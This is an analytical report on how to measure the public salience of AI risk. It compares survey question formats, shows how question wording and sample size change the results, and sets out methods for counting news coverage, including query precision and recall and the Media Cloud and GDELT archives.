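# Measuring How Salient AI Risk Is to the Public Beyond Opinion Polls

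## What salience means and why concern about AI does not measure it

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned in September 2026 that AI could threaten human survival. In that month's round of Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, 1% named the advance of computers and technology as the country's top problem. Both figures can be right because the polls measured different things. Quinnipiac asked people how much a named threat worried them. Gallup's most important problem (MIP) question is open-ended, so people had to supply their own answers.

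Quinnipiac's figure measures concern, which is how worried people say they are about an issue when asked about it directly. Gallup's is closer to salience, which is how much weight and attention an issue gets relative to other issues. A person can be very concerned about AI, inflation and crime all at once, so AI can rank low in salience even among people who find it frightening. Here, AI risk means harm of any kind that people expect from AI, and catastrophic AI risk means loss of control over AI systems, mass harm or extinction.

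One survey measured both concern and salience in the same respondents. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported on 3,008 American registered voters whom the magazine The Argument polled between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Of these voters, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, 6% put AI among their top two issues, and 25% expected extinction but did not put AI in their top two. That leaves about 2% who did both, or roughly 7% of the voters who expected extinction (rounding allows anything from 4% to 11%), hardly more than the 6% among all voters. "Don't care" overstates the result, since an issue outside a person's top two can still matter to them. But expecting extinction seems to do little to make voters rank AI higher.

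Concern about AI does not measure salience, partly because expressing concern takes a respondent no effort. Bromley-Trujillo and Poe (2018) point out in *The importance of salience*, a study of climate policy in the American states, that even politically apathetic people will usually express some concern if a pollster asks. These attitudes exist, but they are fragile. The study therefore treats attention as a separate component of salience, one that requires at least a small effort to find out about the issue. People can also pay attention without worrying, as when they read about AI out of curiosity.

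Policy preference is also distinct from salience. Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. This result shows which policy people want, but not whether they will press legislators for it. Salience and policy preference can diverge over long periods. According to PoliSciData, a companion site for political science textbooks, a 2015 article by Will Jennings and Christopher Wlezien found that answers to the "most important problem" (MIP) question corresponded poorly with the public's preferences on government spending.

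Salience also does not require knowledge. Johns (2010), in *Measuring issue salience in British elections*, found from 2005 British Election Study data that people often named the campaign's prominent issues as most important without being particularly knowledgeable about them. Some may have been reporting what topped the national agenda rather than what mattered to them personally. People can also be familiar with AI without it being salient to them. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of surveys, found awareness and familiarity rising as people knowingly used AI tools, and it treats this separately from how they feel about the technology. The survey researcher Eileen Yam told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that AI is not very front of mind for the public and that about a fifth of respondents choose "not sure" on some questions.

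### Importance and problem status

An issue can be important to nearly everyone without being a problem, as clean tap water is in most American towns. It can also be a problem without being very important, like a pothole at the end of the street. In *On the Salience of Political Issues*, a 2003 working paper that became a journal article in 2005, Wlezien argued that researchers who measure salience with the "most important problem" (MIP) question confuse these two properties.

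The argument starts from a standard model of how people judge politicians. Person *i*'s opinion of a politician, $U_i$, depends on the distance between what the person wants on each issue *j* and where the politician stands:

$$U_i = a + B\sum_j b_{ij}\,|S_{ij}-Q_j|^x + u_i$$

Here $S_{ij}$ is the person's own position, $Q_j$ is the politician's, and $B$ is negative, so support falls as the distance between them grows. The exponent $x$ lets large distances count disproportionately, $a$ is a constant and $u_i$ covers everything else. An issue's importance to a person is its weight $b_{ij}$, and each person's weights add up to 1. To define a problem, Wlezien lets $Q_j$ stand for current policy or for how things have turned out. The further $Q_j$ is from what the person wants, the bigger the problem.

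An issue's score as an "important problem" is its importance multiplied by its problem status. A score of 0.09 could mean importance of 0.9 and problem status of 0.1, or the reverse. The MIP question loses even more information, since each person names only their highest-scoring issue. An issue can therefore drop out of the answers because another one got worse.

Wlezien tested how much this matters with Gallup's American data from 1973 to 2000. An index of leading economic indicators stood in for economic trouble, and the public's net dislike of Russia stood in for foreign threat. Together they accounted for about 73% of the variance in economic answers and just under 60% in foreign-affairs answers. They also accounted for about 68% of the variance in all the other answers, even though those concerned neither the economy nor foreign affairs. Changes in importance can explain at most the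 remaining variance, some of which is survey error. With only 28 yearly observations the percentages are rough, but it is hard to dispute that Americans named other things when the economy improved.

So Gallup's 1% has several possible explanations. People may give AI little weight. They may give it a good deal of weight but expect the harm to come later, which is close to Jain's view that the danger stays theoretical until voters feel it in their own lives. Or the cost of living, which 13% named that month, may have crowded AI out. Good Authority, a site where political scientists explain their research, notes that an economic crisis or a pandemic can similarly take immigration off voters' minds when nothing about immigration has changed.

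Replacing "problem" with "issue" in the question does not fix this. Jennings and Wlezien (2011) compared the two wordings in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?* and found strikingly similar answers. The answers to both mostly reflected problem status, and they concluded that an effective measure of importance "remains elusive".

### The public, media and policy agendas

Researchers refer to the public, media and policy agendas, which are the ranked lists of issues that the public, the news and the government attend to at a given time. An issue can rank high on one list and low on another. Researchers draw a similar distinction between contextual salience, when important political actors give an issue a great deal of attention, and individual salience, when the issue matters to a particular person. *Political Ideology and Issue Importance* describes the two as surely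 interrelated, which is a reason to measure them separately and then compare how they change.

The basic claim of agenda-setting research is that more media coverage of an issue leads people to think it is more important. Walgrave et al. (2009), in *Preceding issue salience and agenda-setting*, count hundreds of studies that support this. The claim is about which issues people think about, not their opinions on those issues.

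Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw first tested the idea empirically in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972). During the 1968 presidential campaign, they interviewed 100 registered voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not yet committed to a candidate and so might be most open to campaign coverage. The interviewers asked, "What are you most concerned about these days?", and told people to answer regardless of what politicians were saying. Although the question uses the word "concerned", it measures salience because respondents had to choose a few things out of everything. Over roughly the same weeks, McCombs and Shaw coded the political news in nine outlets that served the town: five newspapers, two news magazines and two television networks' evening broadcasts. They then compared how much the news and the voters emphasized each of five campaign issues. The correlation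 was 0.967 for major news items and 0.979 for minor ones.

Those correlations are very large, but they rest on only five issues. They also pool all the voters together, so they cannot show that the people who saw more coverage of an issue were the ones who named it. And because the study covered a single point in time, it cannot show whether coverage caused concern. Editors may have covered what their readers already cared about, or the war in Vietnam and unrest in American cities may have increased both news coverage and public worry. Experiments can separate these explanations. In *News That Matters* (1987), Shanto Iyengar and Donald Kinder showed people newscasts edited to contain more stories on a chosen problem, and viewers then rated that problem as more important. This supports an effect of news on the public, but it does not give the size of the effect outside a laboratory. A count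 of news stories about AI risk is therefore evidence about the media agenda, and its link to the public agenda needs a separate test.

*Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities* (Yeager, Larson and colleagues, 2011) describes the usual account of how the public influences the policy agenda. In this account, policymakers learn what troubles the public from letters, telephone calls and polls, and decide partly on that basis which issues get legislative attention, meaning the hearings, bills, speeches, questions and letters that a legislature devotes to an issue. How well this account holds for AI is an empirical question.

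### Which AI risk an indicator measures

*Agenda-Setting Research* (Weaver, McCombs and Shaw, 2004) traces how the field expanded from studying whole issues to studying their attributes too, meaning the aspects of an issue that the news and the public dwell on. This matters a great deal for AI because the term covers harms that have little in common.

People can worry about AI without believing that it could escape human control. Job loss is the most familiar concern. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reported that 27% of American workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked employed Americans about losing their job or having their hours cut because of AI, 41% were worried. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 65% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their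 community (The Star, *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them, poll finds*, 2026). The reasons were local, with 72% citing electricity costs and 64% citing water use (Texas Scorecard, *Poll finds Americans are increasingly opposed to data center construction*, 2026). Chatbot harms, such as bad medical advice or a teenager's dependence on an AI companion, fall on individual users.

The percentage of people concerned about AI does not show which harm concerns them, because polls on different harms can produce nearly the same figure. EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI* reports a 2025 poll in which 72% were at least somewhat concerned about AI's effect on the environment, almost exactly the share that Quinnipiac later found for human survival. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 38% were very concerned about AI in general, and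 in September it found the same share when it asked about human survival. Even a question about harm to humanity is ambiguous, since 52% of Americans in the September poll worried more about people using AI to do harm, while 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents.

People mistake indicators of one harm for indicators of another mostly because both are labelled "AI". A search for "AI" in a newspaper archive returns articles about layoffs alongside warnings of extinction. Journalists call a fight over a substation an AI battle. Gallup's category for computers and technology is broad enough to include every sort of complaint about AI, while a worker who has lost a job to AI might well answer "unemployment" and be counted in a different category. Campaigners also have a motive to combine the harms, because the combined number is bigger. A town's vote against a data centre is good evidence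 of concern about electricity bills and land use, but almost no evidence of concern about catastrophic AI risk unless someone asked the voters about it.

### Indicators and the tests they must pass

Several kinds of record bear on the salience of AI risk:

- Surveys ask people to rank issues, or to name them unprompted.
- Counts of news coverage show how much space editors give the subject.
- Search and page-view data show what people looked up when nobody was asking them.
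- Purchases, donations, boycotts and local votes show where people accepted some cost.
- Messages to legislators show what constituents took the trouble to raise, with or without a campaign's help.
- Hearings, bills and speeches show what the legislature itself did with its time.

Of the six kinds of evidence, all but the surveys are behavioural indicators, which record what people or institutions did rather than what they told a pollster. Behaviour is not automatically better evidence, and this report applies the same tests to all six kinds.

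Content validity is whether an indicator covers what it is supposed to cover. The MIP question has a known weakness for distant or global threats because it asks about the country today. In 2009, Yeager and colleagues randomly assigned members of a national panel to different wordings. Among those asked for the most important problem facing the country, 1% mentioned global warming or the environment, compared with 25% of those asked for the most serious problem the world would face in the future if nothing were done to stop it. Catastrophic AI risk is also global and mostly in the future. News counts also have a content validity problem. Bromley-Trujillo and Poe object that newspaper citations reflect what editors find newsworthy, such as novelty and conflict, more than what the public considers a problem.

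Criterion validity is how well a new measure agrees with an accepted measure of the same thing. An accepted measure of salience is hard to find, so researchers often test new measures against the expected consequences of salience. For example, an issue that matters more to some voters should have more influence on their votes. Niemi and Bartels (1985), in *New Measures of Issue Salience*, applied this check to new survey questions from the 1979 and 1980 American National Election Studies, in which respondents rated how important various issues were to them. People did not give more weight to the issues they had called important when they judged candidates. A survey question about importance can therefore seem sensible without measuring how much weight people give an issue. Researchers often cannot survey political elites at all. Epstein and Segal (2000), in *Measuring Issue Salience*, note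 that nobody can survey Supreme Court justices about which cases matter to them, so researchers have to use surrogate measures.

A stable denominator matters because salience is relative. Salience is usually measured as agenda share, an issue's count divided by the count for all issues in the same period. If a newspaper doubles its output, its AI stories can double while AI's share stays the same. The choice of denominator also changes the result. Gallup accepts several answers per person, so its September 2026 percentages add up to 133%. In that survey, 30% of respondents named the government or poor leadership, but those mentions made up only about 23% of all answers. Wlezien prefers to count respondents because a rise in one issue's share of answers automatically lowers the shares of the others. Analysts can use either denominator if they do so consistently and state which one they used.

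The remaining test is resistance to manipulation, meaning how easily an interested party could move the indicator. Interested parties in AI have money to spend. The Star reported that figures including the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had put tens of millions of dollars into electing AI-friendly candidates and lobbying for light regulation. A random-sample survey is hard to flood because the pollster picks the respondents, but one organisation can inflate a count of emails to Congress by giving thousands of people a prewritten message and a button to send it. These emails are still evidence that a group can mobilise its supporters, and a legislator may respond to them for that reason, but counting them as if each sender had decided to write unprompted is misleading.

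## Survey baselines: how question wording changes the answer on AI

A random sample is hard to flood, but the wording of the question still affects the answer a good deal. In the autumn of 2026, a pollster could truthfully report that 1% of Americans named technology as the country's top problem, that 35% counted AI among the most important issues for their vote, or that 91% considered guardrails on AI important. Much of the spread comes from how far each question makes respondents choose between AI and other issues.

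### Naming a problem unprompted

George Gallup developed the MIP question in the 1930s, and Yeager and colleagues counted more than 450 surveys that had used it between 1950 and 2011. The current wording is "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" It measures which national problem people name without prompting.

Gallup presumably puts most answers about AI in its category "Advancement of computers/technology". That category stood at 1% in April 2026, fell below 0.5% in May, June and July, and returned to 1% in August and September. For the July round, Gallup (2026) interviewed 1,200 adults by telephone. In a sample that size, "below 0.5%" means fewer than 6 people, and a rounded 1% means 6 to 17.

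The category also covers complaints about other technology, such as smartphones and social media, so the share of respondents who named AI must be 1% or less. Few other complaints about AI can be in the jobs category, which held only 1% of respondents in September. More could be in the government category, which held 30%. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes a teacher in Utah who was frustrated that the president opposed regulating AI. If Gallup had called her, she might have answered "the government". The published table does not show how many people in that category had AI in mind.

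An issue that scores 1% can still carry political weight. In September 2026, abortion and crime also stood at 1%, guns stood below 0.5%, and the table shows no mentions of Social Security. Voters care about Social Security, but it scores nothing because few people currently see it as the country's worst problem, which is Wlezien's distinction between importance and problem status.

Answers to the question change quickly when something happens. The share naming war in the Middle East rose from below 0.5% in February 2026 to 8% in April. Immigration rose from 10% to 20% between January and February, then fell to 8% by May. Technology stayed flat, so whatever AI news reached the public in those months did not shift answers the way a war or an immigration dispute did.

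Other open questions give a similar result. In July, Pew Research Center (2026) asked registered voters which one issue they would most like to hear their local congressional candidates talk about. Respondents could name AI without calling it a problem, so this wording avoids one weakness of the MIP question. The cost of living came first among specific issues at 15%, and AI was not among the answers that reached 4%.

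### Picking a top two or three

A list reminds people that AI is an option, so it measures whether they rank AI above nearly everything else once they have thought of it. The Argument's poll of registered voters used this format, and Jain reported that 6% put AI in their top two. If everyone used both picks, AI received about 3% of all picks.

Results in this format depend on the length of the list. If people picked two issues at random, each issue would get 20% on a list of ten and 10% on a list of twenty. Adding an item, or splitting "the economy" into inflation, jobs and taxes, changes the score of every other issue. If an issue gets 6% from one pollster and 9% from another, the difference may come only from their lists. A trend is reliable only if the pollster has kept the list the same.

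(Senior congressional staff have a similar impression of voters: 6% of them expected AI or data centres to be a top-three issue in the midterms, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026).)

### Rating each issue separately

In a rating question, respondents judge each issue separately. Gallup, for example, asks voters whether each issue will be extremely, very, moderately or not that important to their vote for Congress, and a respondent can rate every issue extremely important. Ratings therefore measure how widely people accept that an issue matters, but they are a much weaker guide to what people would put first.

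The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research (AP-NORC) surveyed 1,119 adults between 8 and 12 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that 35% named AI among the most important issues in their vote, compared with 85% for the economy, 84% for the cost of living, 69% for health care and 64% for the Iran war. These figures add up to 337%, so respondents named more than three of these five issues on average.

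Gallup published its midterm ratings at the end of that month. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war led. The version carried by Targeted News Service adds that the poll covered 11 issues and that half of registered voters called the economy and healthcare extremely important. One of the 11 was data-centre construction, which EconoTimes puts at 30%. That figure is striking for an issue that barely existed a few years earlier, but a rating of data centres is weak evidence of how important voters consider catastrophic AI risk.

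*Americans See Health Care Costs, Deficit, Inflation as Big Problems* (Gracia and Shepard, 2026) reports an April 2026 survey in which Pew asked 5,103 adults whether each of 13 things was a very big problem for the country. AI was not on the list, so the survey provides no evidence about whether the public considers it a very big problem. The survey is still useful because Gallup asked its open question in the same month, and comparing the two shows how much a rating and an unprompted answer can differ for the same issue.

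| Issue, April 2026 | Gracia and Shepard: a very big problem | Gallup: named as most important problem |
|---|---|---|
| Health care (Pew: its affordability) | 73% | 3% |
| Inflation | 66% | 11% |
| Federal budget deficit | 64% | 2% |
| Drugs (Pew: drug addiction) | 55% | below 0.5% |
| Guns (Pew: gun violence) | 49% | below 0.5% |
| Climate change (Gallup: with environment) | 39% | 1% |
| Immigration (Pew: illegal immigration) | 38% | 11% |
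| Unemployment | 36% | 2% |

The categories do not match exactly, but that cannot explain gaps this large. The issues also rank differently in the two formats. Climate change and illegal immigration got almost the same rating, yet roughly ten times as many people named immigration unprompted. Many Americans say the deficit is a very big problem, but hardly any put it ahead of everything else. The gap between AI's 35% in one format and 1% in the other is not unusual among these issues.

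### Forcing a trade-off

Researchers can make issues compete by asking people which of two matters more, such as AI or crime, without allowing "both" as an answer. If enough people compare enough different pairs, researchers can rank the issues by the share of comparisons each one wins, even when the list is far too long for anyone to rank directly. This format measures relative priority across the whole list, including among issues that nobody would put in their top two.

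Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reports that AI came 29th out of 39 issues in a ranking by Blue Rose Research, David Shor's polling firm. It says AI ranked above guns, climate change, child care, gas prices and abortion, and had risen more than any other issue over the previous year. Both "AI matters more to voters than abortion" and "28 issues matter more to voters than AI" are fair descriptions of the result. Only ten issues ranked below AI, and the five named here are half of them. The ranking also doesn't show the size of the gaps between issues, so AI could be just behind the issue in 20th place or far behind it.

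Blue Rose also asked respondents to choose between federal help for workers who lose their jobs to AI and incentives for American technology companies to keep innovating and outcompete other countries. Nearly 60% chose help for workers, as did 50% of people who voted for Donald Trump in 2024. The wording probably raised support for this option, since the alternative included the phrase "even if it allows tech companies to profit while eliminating jobs", while the option to help workers mentioned no downside. Because both options concern AI policy, the question measures policy preference and not salience.

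### Asking about the worry directly

Direct questions, which name the threat and ask for a reaction, measure concern and produce the largest numbers. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 8 October 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. The poll also asked about goals for the government, without making respondents choose between them. About 8 in 10 considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, about as many wanted it to protect the workforce, and around half rated promoting innovation as highly.

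A Reuters/Ipsos poll from the same week found that most voters thought the Trump administration and Congress were not taking AI's risks seriously enough and wanted new regulations (Political Wire, *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously*, 2026). The question presupposes that the risks deserve serious attention, and many people will say that politicians neglect almost any issue.

Some questions that mention AI barely measure opinions about AI. Ortutay and Sanders report that 67% of respondents in the AP-NORC poll disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, but 64% disapproved of his performance as president in a later AP-NORC survey. Most of the 67% could be expressing a dislike of Trump rather than a view on his AI policy.

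### Whether AI salience is low, rising or both

One person can give all these answers without contradicting themselves. Suppose a nurse thinks AI is moving too fast and wants the government to keep it under control. If a pollster named AI, she would say it was important to her vote. If asked for her top two issues, she would pick health care and the cost of living, and to Gallup's monthly question she would answer "inflation". The polls also sampled different groups, though this matters less than the question format. The Argument and Pew's campaign question covered registered voters, while Gallup's monthly question covers all adults.

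AI ranks far below the economy in every question format that compares the two, so the case that AI salience is low does not depend on any one of these numbers. The pattern holds when respondents name issues unprompted and when they choose from a list, and the gap is 50 points when they can select as many issues as they like. Even among voters in The Argument's survey who expected extinction, only around 7% ranked AI in their top two issues. Gallup's technology category stood at 1% even while leaders of AI companies were publicly calling for a slowdown and data centres featured in major political races.

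The case that AI is rising fast as an issue starts with Blue Rose, where it climbed more in a year than any other of the 39 issues. Opposition to a local AI data centre rose from 65% in Quinnipiac's March poll to 72% in September. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reported a May Gallup poll in which seven in ten adults opposed one, and 48% of all adults were strongly opposed. *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (PBS News, 2026) reported that Americans had also grown more concerned over the year about AI's effect on the environment. The MIP question would miss the early part of such a rise, because an issue can triple from 0.3% to 0.9% and move only from "below 0.5%" to "1%" in the published table.

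The evidence that AI's salience is low is much stronger than the evidence that it is rising fast. Most of the upward trends are in concern, and two of them are about data centres or the environment. Of these results, only the Blue Rose ranking compares AI with other issues over time, and a small change in support can move an issue near the bottom of a list past several others. A rise still seems more likely than not.

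The growth in salience could also speed up. In a discussion of The Argument's poll, Jain compared AI with abortion rights. Polls showed that ending *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular, but they did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it. He expects something similar if AI's harms become real to voters. This is an analogy and a forecast, so it should not count as evidence that salience has already risen, but it is a good reason not to treat a low score in 2026 as a prediction for 2028.

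### Asking about the world's future

The MIP question asks about this country today, which puts a global risk that lies mostly ahead at a disadvantage in both scope and timing. The first experiment by Yeager and colleagues, in September 2009, helps to separate the two effects. It tested the wordings that produced 1% and 25% for the environment, along with two intermediate ones, and each of the 906 respondents answered one of the four.

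| Problem the question asked for | Economy or unemployment | Global warming or environment | Terrorism | Nuclear weapons | Disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facing the country today | 49% | 1% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Facing the world today | 32% | 7% | 6% | 1% | 1% |
| Facing the world in the future | 21% | 14% | 6% | 3% | 1% |
| Most serious for the world in the future if nothing is done | 10% | 25% | 10% | 2% | 1% |

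The last wording is meant to capture problems that some people may expect to be terrible if ignored but also expect society to deal with. They would leave such problems out if asked only what the future will be like. Many people probably think about AI this way.

A telephone survey of 1,005 adults two months later gave nearly the same result: mentions of the environment rose from 2% under the traditional wording to 21% under the last one. A third experiment measured the effect of each wording change separately, using 12 versions of the question and 3,486 members of an online panel. On average, replacing "country" with "world" added 10 percentage points to mentions of the environment, asking about the future instead of today added 6, and "if nothing is done to stop it" added 2. Replacing "important" with "serious" made no detectable difference. The third sample was not random and only 2.1%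 of the people invited took part, but its results matched those of the first two studies for the wordings they shared.

The new wording might not raise AI's score as much as it raised the environment's. In the third experiment, the three effective changes multiplied the odds of naming the environment by 4.38, 3.20 and 1.42, or about 20 in all. The same increase for AI would turn a score of 1% into about 17%. But in the last two columns of the table, nuclear weapons reached only 2% or 3% when people thought about the world's future, and disease stayed at 1%, even in the middle of the swine flu pandemic. The new wording raised the scores of problems that people already had in mind as threats to the future, and AI might or might not be one of them.

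The practical solution is to ask each question of a random half of the sample and to give AI its own code in both. Asking everyone both questions is cheaper, but the first answer can influence the second, which is why Yeager and colleagues analysed only the first question each person received in the telephone survey. Gallup has regularly asked a suitable question since 2000, about the "most important problem facing our nation 25 years from now". Its wording is still limited to "our nation", though, and in the third experiment, changing the question to refer to the future but not the world raised mentions of the environment only from 1% to 4%.

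Yeager and colleagues do not consider the traditional question flawed, and they are right to keep it. A high score on the future question would show that people regard AI as a serious future threat, but not that they give it weight now. That gap can last. Environmental problems were at 1% in Gallup's September 2026 poll, the same as under the traditional wording in 2009. Still, the people who named the environment were expressing real concern. In the telephone survey, 24% of those who wanted a lot or a great deal of federal effort on future problems named it, compared with 11% of those who wanted less.

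### How many interviews a 1% issue needs

Any survey that tracks AI at around 1% has a problem with sample size. For a simple random sample, the 95% margin of error is

$$\text{margin} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the share who gave the answer and $n$ is the number of interviews. With $p = 0.01$ and $n = 1{,}200$, the margin is about 0.6 percentage points. That sounds precise, but it is more than half of the 1% itself.

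Pollsters give some respondents more weight than others so that the sample resembles the population, but this increases the random error. Gallup reports a margin of 4 points for a share of 50% in its 1,200 interviews, while the formula without weighting gives 2.8. The square of the ratio between these margins, about 2, is the design effect, the factor by which weighting inflates the variance. (Because Gallup rounds its margin, the design effect could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 2.5.) Gallup's 1,200 interviews therefore carry roughly as much information as 600 unweighted ones, and the margin on a 1% result grows to about 0.8 points. A symmetrical margin also works poorly this close to zero. The Wilson interval, which handles small shares better, runs from about 0.5% to 2.2%.

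Detecting a change is harder still, because both surveys contain error. To compare a share $p_1$ in one wave with $p_2$ in the next, each wave needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

interviews. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. For a rise from 1% to 2%:

$$n = \frac{7.84 \times (0.0099 + 0.0196)}{0.0001} \approx 2{,}300$$

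With a design effect of 2, an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of AI's share from 1% to 2% requires about 4,600 interviews per wave. Comparing two ordinary Gallup months would give only about a 30% chance. With those samples, the share would need to jump from 1% to about 3.4% for an 80% chance of detection. Headlines about technology moving from "below 0.5%" to "1%" in a month are therefore close to worthless as evidence of a real change.

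The cheapest remedy is to pool months. Four rounds of 1,200 give 4,800 interviews, just enough to compare one four-month block with another. But a pooled series cannot show which month the change came in, which matters for finding out whether the public shifted before Congress did. A bigger survey avoids this problem. Pew's April survey had 5,103 respondents and a margin of error of 1.6 points, which implies a design effect of about 1.4, so two waves of that size could detect a rise from 1% to 2% without pooling.

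Pooling also requires unrounded numbers. Gallup's technology category was below 0.5% in each month from May to July and between 0.5% and 1.5% in both August and September. Assuming 1,200 interviews a month, a rise in the pooled share from 0.3% to 1.0% would be statistically significant even after weighting, but a rise from 0.45% to 0.55% would be noise. The published percentages fit both cases, so an analyst who wants to know whether mentions of AI rose in 2026 has to get the individual responses from Gallup and count the AI answers separately.

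## Counting news coverage of AI risk

A monthly survey of 1,200 people is too small to show when public attention to an issue changed if only 1% of respondents name it. News archives hold thousands of stories for every day going back years, so an analyst can track the media agenda week by week at little cost. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, found that the share of *Wall Street Journal* articles containing both an AI term and a risk term rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025. This is a 25-fold increase, but articles containing both terms are not necessarily about AI risk.

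### From an archive to an agenda share

A count of news coverage takes six steps.

1. Choose the outlets and keep the list fixed for the whole period. National newspapers and local television stations have different agendas, and an outlet that joins the list halfway through can create a rise by itself.

2. Write the query. Most queries require an AI term and a harm term. Shen used 33 AI terms and 139 words related to risk and uncertainty, matched "AI" only in capitals to avoid the surname Ai, and left out "LLM" because it is also a law degree. Requiring both terms in the same paragraph removes many articles in which the risk has nothing to do with AI.

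3. Remove duplicates. Exact matching misses many of them because outlets edit stories after publishing them. GDELT Project's *Looking back on four months of the Global Difference Graph* reports that 19.5% of articles changed their headline or text within a week. It is safer to treat two stories as copies if they share most of their wording. Syndicated stories need a decision, since a wire report in 200 newspapers is one piece of reporting but 200 decisions to print it. Count it once to measure how much reporting exists, or 200 times to measure what readers could see.

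4. Divide by all stories from the same outlets in the same period, after treating duplicates in the same way, to get the agenda share. When one outlet publishes far more than the others, it is better to calculate each outlet's share and average them.

5. Classify the stories by type of risk. A story can cover both job losses and extinction, so the categories may add up to more than 100%.

6. Check a sample by hand. Two people should code the same stories without seeing each other's answers, because if they often disagree, the definitions are too vague for software to apply either.

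### Precision and recall

The hand-coded sample provides two measures of a query's accuracy. Precision is the share of the returned stories that are relevant, and recall is the share of all relevant stories that the query returned:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{relevant stories returned}}{\text{all stories returned}}\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{\text{relevant stories returned}}{\text{all relevant stories}}$$

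In an example with invented numbers, an archive holds 100,000 stories each for March and April, and 400 of each month's stories discuss AI risk, so the true agenda share is 0.40% in both months. A loose query matches stories that contain "AI" and "risk" anywhere in the text. A narrow query matches stories that mention an AI term and a specific harm in the same paragraph. In April, technology companies report their earnings, and the number of irrelevant stories that match each query doubles.

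| Invented example | Stories returned | Relevant | Precision | Recall | Apparent agenda share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose query, March | 2,000 | 360 | 18% | 90% | 2.00% |
| Loose query, April | 3,640 | 360 | 10% | 90% | 3.64% |
| Narrow query, March | 350 | 280 | 80% | 70% | 0.35% |
| Narrow query, April | 420 | 280 | 67% | 70% | 0.42% |

The loose query inflates the March count fivefold. It also shows an 82% rise in April, when coverage of AI risk did not change. The narrow query misses more relevant stories but measures both the level and the trend more accurately. Multiplying the number of returned stories by precision and dividing by recall gives the true count of 400 in every row, provided the analyst measures precision again in April. A precision figure from 2023 may be badly wrong for 2026.

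Precision is easy to estimate. If 160 of 200 randomly chosen matches are relevant, precision is 80%, give or take about 5.5 points. Recall is harder to estimate because missed stories are rare among the unmatched ones. In the example, the loose query missed 40 stories among 98,000, so a random sample of 1,000 unmatched stories would probably contain none. A practical alternative is to hand-code a sample of all stories that contain any AI term and calculate the share of relevant ones that the query matched. This still misses relevant stories that use no AI term, which should be few.

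Researchers often combine precision $P$ and recall $R$ into an F1 score, $2PR/(P+R)$. This score doesn't show whether the count is too high or too low. Precision of 90% with recall of 70% gives the same score as the reverse, but the first undercounts by 22% and the second overcounts by 29%.

Real queries can be as loose as the invented one. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) searched 12 English-language outlets for "AI" or "artificial intelligence" and got 48,201 articles, including some about Air India. They then had a language model list each article's three central topics and kept only the 8,924 articles (19%) that had AI among them.

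Shen's query has a similar problem. A statistical model sorted the *Journal* articles into 18 topics, and Shen read the 20 most typical articles in each, looking for a substantive discussion of harm from AI. In four topics, only 7 of the 80 articles had one. Shen dropped those topics from the later analysis, but the rise from 0.31% to 7.70% still includes them. Some of that rise is probably due to business stories that mention AI in passing and an unrelated risk elsewhere. Coverage of AI risk almost certainly rose a great deal, but 25-fold is not a reliable estimate of how much.

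### Media Cloud, GDELT and how archives change

Media Cloud is the easier of the two large free archives to use for this work. *Media Cloud 2.0* (Bermejo, Bhargava et al., 2026) describes a searchable collection of more than 1.8 billion online stories from around the world. For any query and list of outlets, Media Cloud returns the daily number of matching stories and their percentage of all stories, so researchers do not have to find the total separately. It does not provide the full text, for copyright reasons.

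Media Cloud's coverage is uneven over time. It collects most stories from the feeds where outlets list new articles, and it has data on an outlet only from the date it began following the outlet's feed. An outlet with no AI stories in 2015 may have been missing from the archive that year. Only about half of the nearly 150,000 feeds it tracks return valid data. The team replaced its old system in December 2023 and finished reprocessing the historical stories in September 2025, so an old count may not match the same query today. Bermejo and colleagues acknowledge that the archive favours the places and topics that they and their collaborators study.

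GDELT, the Global Database of Events, Language and Tone, is broader but harder to use. The WTO describes it as covering broadcast, print and web news in over 100 languages, with updates every 15 minutes. According to a UC San Diego Library guide, its search interface goes back to 2017 and returns up to 250 articles at a time, while the raw data take up about 2.5 terabytes per year. The GDELT Project also changed how it files events. Until the end of March 2013 it used the date they happened, and since then it has used the date it found them in the news. Hoffmann, Santos and colleagues examined GDELT's protest records for six European countries over seven years in *Lifting the Veil on the Use of Big Data News Repositories*. They warn that the size of such an archive can make its data seem more valid than they are.

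Researchers may also be unable to get the text of many articles they find. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, used GDELT to find 921,057 links to AI-related articles from six countries. They kept the 178,172 from outlets on a Media Cloud list, mainly to exclude press releases and news aggregators. They could get the text of only 31,252 of these (17.5%) because of paywalls, dead links and similar obstacles. The sample therefore leans towards free outlets, which may cover AI differently from paywalled newspapers.

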